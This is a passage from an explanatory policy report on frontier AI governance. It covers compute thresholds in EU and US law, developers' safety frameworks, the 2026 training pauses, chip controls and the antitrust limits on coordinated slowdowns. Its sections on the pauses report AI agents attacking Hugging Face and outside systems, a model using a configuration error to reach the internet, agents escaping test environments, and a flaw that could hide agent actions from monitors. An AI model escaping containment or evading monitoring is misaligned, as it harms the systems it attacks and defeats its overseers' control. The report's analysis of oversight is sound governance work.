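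These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, a year later, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

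### State laws and a rescinded federal rule

The first US rule to set a training-compute threshold was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

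California later adopted the higher number in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model intending to use that much compute, so the law applies before the total reaches 10^26.

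Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new frontier model and regularly send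 the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

The revenue test excludes small companies from the large-developer category, but it can be slow to include those that grow quickly. A start-up that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028, even if it trains one of the world's most capable models in the meantime. The legislature recognised that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and said that further legislation might then be needed.

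SB 53 also connects compute to capability. Compute and revenue determine which companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to drop a voluntary limit quietly, although the state does not set the limit.

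New York took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The final version also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue test. A developer that operates in all these places has to meet the earliest deadline and the strictest version of each duty.

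### When developers test their own models

In their early safety policies, developers used compute to schedule tests. They measured "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method gives the same performance with half as many operations, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without using more operations. If the developer also doubles the number of operations, its effective compute grows fourfold.

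Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for tests after each twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after each sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time intervals for testing, because fine-tuning can improve a model without using much compute. During a tenfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would have triggered three rounds of tests, and the other two companies' rules would have triggered one each.

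Developers use growth triggers because they can't test a model continuously, and it might acquire a dangerous skill between tests. If a developer knows roughly how quickly skills grow with effective compute, it can schedule tests close enough together to leave a margin of safety. But the adjustment for better methods relies on the developer's judgement, so outsiders would find effective compute much harder to check than the raw count.

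The companies' later policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research that models carry out themselves.

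Capability thresholds are more closely tied than compute thresholds to the harms companies want to prevent, but they require more judgement. Testers have to decide which tasks represent a dangerous skill, how hard to try to elicit it, and how well the model must perform. Two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, even if their estimates of its training compute differ by only a few percent.

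### When law and company policy disagree

A large developer that sells in both the EU and California might have two models. The small one is a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that is unusually good at hacking and exceeds the company's cybersecurity threshold. The large one took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the company trained it inefficiently, and it stays below all of the company's thresholds.

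| Rule | Small model, skilled at hacking | Large model, less capable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it | Developer must notify the Commission; systemic-risk duties apply unless it accepts a rebuttal |
| California's SB 53 | No duties for this model | Transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports |
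| Developer's own policy | Stronger safeguards before release | Tests, but no extra safeguards |
| Executive Order 14409 | May be a covered frontier model; participation voluntary | Unlikely to be covered |

The small model is more worrying because the strictest requirement on it comes from a policy that the company wrote and can change. California only encourages developers to report incidents with models below its threshold. In the EU, the systemic-risk duties apply to any model that matches the most advanced ones, whatever its training compute. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends only on compute, so the Commission may not learn of the model until it is on sale or causes trouble. It is also unclear whether a model that is excellent at hacking but ordinary at everything else would count as matching the most advanced ones.

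The legal duties apply to the large model even though the company sees little danger in it. In California, the company mostly has to publish tests it has already done. In the EU, it can contest the classification but must comply in the meantime. The burden is real but limited, and both governments learn about a very large training run that could have produced a more dangerous model.

Laws and company policies also differ in how they treat powerful models that a developer uses internally and never sells. Company policies can apply as soon as a model shows a dangerous capability. California requires large developers to report the risks they have assessed from internal use. Legal opinion is divided on whether the EU's AI Act covers such models. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market.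 Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly.

The Commission's guidelines give some support to both sides on whether the law covers models kept in-house. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and may require notification before training ends. But they also define the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the EU market. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, developers can't be sure that in-house models fall outside the law.

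### Is compute still a good proxy?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. Epoch explained that OpenAI had found it could gain more from extra reinforcement learning than from a larger initial training run. GPT-5 was more capable on most tests, so a regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order of capability.

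This is good evidence against using compute to compare models of similar size, but weaker evidence against using it to separate frontier models from models a hundred times smaller. Epoch relied on estimates because OpenAI had not published its figures. Epoch also expected training compute to rise again in the next generation as OpenAI scaled up its newer methods.

Distilled models are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model can develop more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above the EU's line. Better training methods have the same effect over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold.

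To identify the most advanced models, a government should raise the threshold as developers use more compute, because 10^25 FLOP no longer puts a model at the frontier. It would need a separate threshold to catch every model with a particular dangerous skill, and should lower that one as the skill takes less compute to produce.

The EU and California mainly pursue the first aim. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that they keep covering frontier models. The companies' capability thresholds serve the second aim better, because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after other models overtake it.

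Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision as well. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission can change the number without a new law but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, and that dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

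LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing an internal note, that the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold before it improves those criteria, fewer developers will have needless duties, but small models with dangerous capabilities will be no easier to find.

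Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism. The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy and says it will keep looking for alternatives that are relatively easy to assess. Its main argument for a compute threshold is that developers plan their use of compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will reach the threshold. They can then hire testers, prepare safeguards and notify the regulator while the model is still in training. A capability test can't give a definite answer that early, although developers can test copies saved during training and try to predict the final result.

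Compute is also easy to estimate and relatively easy to check. A small company can work out in minutes that it is far below 10^25 FLOP, whereas a serious test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs specialists. An auditor can compare a developer's estimate with the number of chips it used and how long they ran. Training compute does well on three criteria that California must consider when it reviews its definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

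These advantages make compute more useful as a first filter than as a final measure of danger. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, since a developer above the compute threshold can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The filter is less effective below the threshold, where a developer has no duty to tell the Commission that its model is unusually capable. A government could close part of that gap by requiring developers to report any model that crosses one of their own published capability thresholds, whatever its training compute. This would add little work for developers that already run the tests, but it might tempt some of them to set their thresholds higher.

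### Thresholds that developers can't see

Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, with the help of a classified test of cyber capabilities. The text in the Federal Register mentions no amount of compute, so a small model could be covered and a larger one left out if the small one is better at hacking.

If the government published the tasks in such a test, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry US agencies most. These are good reasons for secrecy, but it also makes a threshold much less useful for planning. Developers can run a public capability test on saved copies of a model during training to see how close they are to the threshold. If the test is classified, developers may not know the questions or the score that counts, and may not notice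 when the government changes either of them.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its trusted partners on 1 November. If it learns on 20 October that the model is covered, and agrees to give the government the full 30 days of access beforehand, it cannot release the model to them before 19 November. If it had known in September, it could have kept the original date. A developer that wants to avoid such surprises has to assume that every new model will be covered, which may needlessly delay models that turn out not to be.

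The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask the government about models still under development, and by directing agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". An early answer may become outdated, however, because further training can change a model's abilities.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the public and competing developers to judge whether the NSA has set the threshold too high or applies the same standard to every company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps. To help developers plan without publishing the test, the government could tell security-cleared staff at each developer, at agreed points during training, roughly how far the model is from the threshold.

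## Pausing training and controlling chips

Developers can stop or delay their own training, and governments can make the chips needed for training harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. A pause by one company slows AI development as a whole only if other companies don't make up the difference, so some developers and their employees have called for a slowdown that covers everyone. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

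### What a developer can pause

A developer can pause one stage of training without pausing the others. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks in an environment, a simulated setting with its own software and a way to score the results. Many environments let the model use tools to run code or open web pages. A model with tools can do harm during training, for example by escaping its environment and getting into another company's computers.

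A developer that stops reinforcement learning, or stops it only in the riskier environments, lowers the risk of an accident during training. Delaying pretraining gives the developer more time to prepare for its next model but doesn't reduce the risk from the models it already has. The developer can also stop its staff and automated agents from using a model with tools.

Withholding a finished model does less than pausing training, because training and internal use continue. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but not accidents inside the company.

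### What a government can restrict

Export controls on chips mainly affect foreign developers. A government can also restrict exports of the machines that make chips, which slows other countries' efforts to make their own chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep both the chips and the machines from China, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

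A ban on exporting a chip does not by itself stop a foreign company from renting it over the internet. A developer that can't import 10,000 chips might rent them in a data centre in a third country and send its training code there. To prevent this, a government has to restrict remote access too. It needs help from cloud providers, because they know who their customers are and how much computing each one rents. It could require them to check customers' identities and report very large orders. A customer might still avoid detection by using a shell company or spreading its order over several providers, although splitting one training run between distant data centres usually makes it slower.

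Data centres also need electricity. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A grid connection of 140 megawatts then supports 100,000 chips, while one of 100 megawatts supports about 71,000. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and about 41 days on 71,000. A government that delays power connections can therefore slow domestic developers without licensing their training runs. But the delay also slows everything else in the data centre, including work for customers.

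| Restriction | Developers it affects most | How they might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Foreign developers | Smuggle chips or rent them elsewhere |
| Remote access and cloud customers | Developers that rent their chips | Use shell companies or several providers |
| Power connections | Developers that need new data centres at home | Generate power on site or build abroad |

Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips: MATCH, which covers chipmaking equipment; AI Overwatch, which would let Congress review chip exports; and Chip Security, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. thezvi, who lists the bills in the AI newsletter commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports them.

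### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused training after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

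Anthropic's pauses in July and August were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pauses came after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered more kinds of work. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that it applied to all other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press.

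That pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some got out of their environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they used and tightened its network restrictions. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an offline setting with several layers of isolation.

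OpenAI set the condition for resuming training and decided for itself that it had met that condition. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI did substantial work during the pause, but they largely have to rely on its word that the work was enough.

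Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, putting off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its main reasons were to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan website, pretraining moved from November to January, and Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

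| Developer | Work paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

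A training run that starts late may finish less late, because the developer can add chips while it waits. Suppose Anthropic's run would have taken 120 days from November, and that by January the company has 25% more chips for it. The run then takes 96 days, and the model is 18 days late instead of 42. The extra time before training is still useful for security work, but the public gets less additional time to prepare than the announcement suggests.

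Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The company had listed its shares less than two weeks before. The rise is weak evidence that the delay did not worry investors, since it covers one morning's trading and the same announcement included proposals for legislation.

### How much compute rivals take up

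Suppose a developer pauses training and gives up 100 units of computing power, and its rivals take up 70 of them. The total used for frontier training falls by 30, so the rivals have offset 70% of the pause.

Prices help to determine that share. When one large buyer leaves the market, computing gets cheaper. Let b be the number of extra units that rivals buy for each $1 fall in price. Let s be the number that suppliers stop producing, or sell to customers who don't train frontier models, for each $1 fall. Then:

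share taken up by rivals = b/(b + s)

If b = 7 and s = 3, the price falls by $10, rivals take 70 units, and the other 30 leave frontier training. Rivals' share will be higher if few other customers want the chips, and lower if chip makers can quickly cut production.

Export policy changes b. Suppose that 4 of the 7 extra units per dollar go to rivals at home and 3 to rivals abroad. If the government stops the foreign rivals from buying or renting chips, b falls to 4/7, or about 57%, and the net cut rises from 30 units to 43. Export controls can therefore make a domestic pause more effective, but they don't restrict domestic rivals, who pay slightly less for compute as a result.

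Contracts affect how much computing power reaches the market. If 60 of the developer's 100 units are on a long lease that forbids subletting, it releases only 40. Rivals take 28 of those, so frontier training falls by 72 units overall. The developer still pays for the other 60 but can use them to serve customers or do safety research.

Short pauses probably free very little computing power for rivals. A competitor could hardly sign a contract for OpenAI's chips, move its data and start a training run in 11 days. But it could win over some of OpenAI's customers and use the revenue to buy more computing power later.

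Anthropic's delay did not lead all its competitors to stop releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had probably planned these releases before it knew of the delay, and they don't show that it used any capacity Anthropic had given up.

A pause can raise risk even if it lowers total compute, because rivals may be less careful than the developer that paused. If rivals take up 70 of the 100 units of compute that the developer gives up, the pause reduces risk only if they create less than about 1.4 times as much risk per unit as that developer would have (100/70 ≈ 1.43).

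Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, takes account of competitors and drops the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead can pause for a while and still be first to reach the next level of ability, but if its lead is short, a rival soon gets there anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

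In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a related argument for staying ahead. He writes that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers, and that this works best when Anthropic leads. He admits that leading also speeds up the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic's efforts push others to race on capabilities as well as on safety, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Neither has measured whether the effect on safety or on capabilities is larger.

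A rule like Anthropic's has a serious weakness if every developer adopts it. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If none has a significant lead, none has to pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone pause. Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary, and it would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

### Proposals to slow down together

Whether developers can solve this problem by themselves depends on what each would gain by cheating. Suppose two developers each get a benefit of 5 if both pause and 0 if neither does. A developer that pauses alone loses 4. If carrying on alone gains a developer only 2, each prefers to pause as long as it is sure the other will, so they need only a reliable way to check on each other. If carrying on alone gains it 8, each will be tempted to break an agreement to pause, and someone has to enforce it.

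*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper written before the pauses of 2026, examines how frontier developers could all pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. It notes that earlier calls for a moratorium had not been tied to test results showing such capabilities.

In 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter did not ask companies to slow down immediately. OpenAI responded that the world might need to slow AI progress at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools, led by the US government. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed the letter.

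The letter did not specify what to slow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. The group had earlier proposed an international plan, but here suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, went further and called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei argued that AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

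Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

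*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how limits in the second step might work. Companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can attack software by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before further training. Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

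Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. This is a good answer to the charge that a pause only postpones the problem, but it also means a slowdown would achieve little if companies don't do the research. Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

OpenAI has proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing each training run, instead of keeping to a general speed. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model with tools, the developer might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then shut it down in time. OpenAI's tests before the October restart produced evidence of this kind. A safety case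 makes a company's reasoning easier to check, but it restrains the company only if someone else can reject it.

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary coordination to legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies, and safety thresholds for companies to meet before going further. He also suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety work.

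The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a developer needs 150 days to build the next model with its old AI. It keeps working at that speed during the wait, then switches to the new AI.

| Waiting period | Time to next model if the new AI makes research 1.5 times as fast | Time if it makes research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 15 days |
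| 14 days | 105 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 69 days |
| 90 days | 130 days | 96 days |

A wait of w days delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/k) days, where k is how many times faster research goes with the new AI. With a modest speed-up, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the next model by less than five days. With a tenfold speed-up, the same rule would nearly double the time between models. So the wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to study a new model. The calculation assumes that research determines when the next model is ready. If the developer is waiting for chips anyway, the delay may be smaller.

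Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports Amodei's principles but suspects that an unwilling company could game required risk reports without much difficulty.

### The case against a slowdown

President Trump rejected the September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. On this view, a slowdown would give up some or all of the American lead over China, along with military and economic power. Supporters of this view argue that a slightly safer American model would do little to make up for a Chinese model overtaking it.

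Amodei's own estimates give this objection some support. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while the slowdown he hopes for would gain a year or two. If China kept its pace, it could catch up before the slowdown had gained that much time. To address this, Amodei proposes combining the slowdown with chip controls, better protection against theft of model weights, and limits on the unauthorised copying of models through distillation. These measures could lengthen the US lead while US companies slowed down.

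How quickly China would catch up also depends on how much its developers rely on American models and methods. If they rely on them heavily, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and they may slow down too. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly in the ability to advance the frontier without following others. If that is right, the United States could pause for longer than its lead in months implies and still stay ahead.

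*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers, according to Alberto. Chip controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make it harder to persuade China to take part. Before the two countries' talks in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that they should discuss ways to moderate the speed of AI development. It didn't expect a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to test whether China was willing to talk.

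Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason for doubting that the whole industry needs to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. If each company holds back a model when it finds a problem, an industry-wide slowdown may be unnecessary. Leaving the decision to each company works for problems that it can see in its own model and has good reason to fix, but works less well when competition makes every company test too quickly or when most of the harm would fall on other people.

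Others suspect the motives of the companies that want to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worried more about the regulators. He said Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to keep the officials who have power over it honest. Companies with many lawyers might also write rules that keep smaller companies out. A leading company can benefit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger, so these criticisms are more relevant to who should set limits than to whether there should be any.

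### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

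An agreement to slow down is legally risky because it can look like an agreement to restrict output. If four car makers agreed to build fewer cars, a court would normally condemn the agreement per se. AI developers that agree to release new models less often also give customers less than competition would. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as per se illegal.

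Even the rule of reason might not help AI developers much. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies usually can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers would do better to argue that common safety standards make customers trust the products and buy more of them.

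The form of the agreement also affects the antitrust risk. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a joint investment in safety research in which each company still sets its own timetable. The joint research is much easier to defend. A 1984 statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives partial protection. It guarantees the rule of reason for some joint research and limits damages if the companies notify the government.

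Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not make the plan legal, and the department can change its mind. A waiver from the agencies would probably have a similar limit, since a promise not to sue binds only the agency that makes it. Only Congress can exempt the conduct from antitrust law.

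| Measure | Effect on the federal agencies | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department states its current intentions | None directly |
| Agency waiver or guidance | Agencies say what they don't plan to challenge | None directly |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Agencies can't challenge the conduct it covers | Courts must dismiss claims about that conduct |

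Private lawsuits are a serious threat because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days of Amodei's September essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

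To win, the consumers must show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders held similar opinions. Each company can reply that it chose its own policy after reading Amodei's essay. Google's frequent autumn releases make a general slowdown harder to see, and Anthropic decided on its November delay after the consumers had sued. But a court could look closely at private contacts. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

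### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. The industry may have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Lehane, however, thought the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

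Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and added that the president would set AI policy. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, complained similarly about a few companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver.

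The Justice Department has been more welcoming but has not endorsed an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Its position could change, since Trump in July nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The department published guidance on AI on 3 December, but on a separate matter. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

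Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also see no need for an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said competition law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

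Several lawyers think the companies have options other than a waiver. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* identifies several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. One model is a 2014 joint statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. The statement covers technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, but not prices, output or business plans.

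By analogy, two developers could probably tell each other about a new jailbreak or publish a common test for hacking ability. Regular meetings between companies, such as those the Accord calls for, should be fairly safe if they keep to these subjects. Exchanging release dates would be riskier, and agreeing on a maximum size for training runs or a joint six-month delay would be riskier still. The 2014 statement does not settle those cases, as Mondaq points out. The business lobby was still debating them in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

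Much of the disagreement about a waiver comes from treating these activities as one. Khan, Kanter and Woodward are persuasive about technical cooperation, which is most of what companies need to make individual models safer. But the slowdown in Amodei's second step requires competitors to limit their output together, and assurances from officials would not protect them from lawsuits by subscribers.

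A statute that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law and not an agreement with its competitors. US competition law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a statute. Amodei's November proposals call for legislation of this kind. They would not need an antitrust waiver, but they would have to pass Congress and either be signed by a president who has promised not to slow AI down or win enough votes to override his veto.

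## Government testing before release

Congress has passed no such limit, so the US government mostly influences releases by testing models beforehand, with the developer's consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, describes how this should work for models that are good at hacking. Separate agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also cover biological and chemical risks. Neither arrangement lets testers stop a release.

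### Executive Order 14409 step by step

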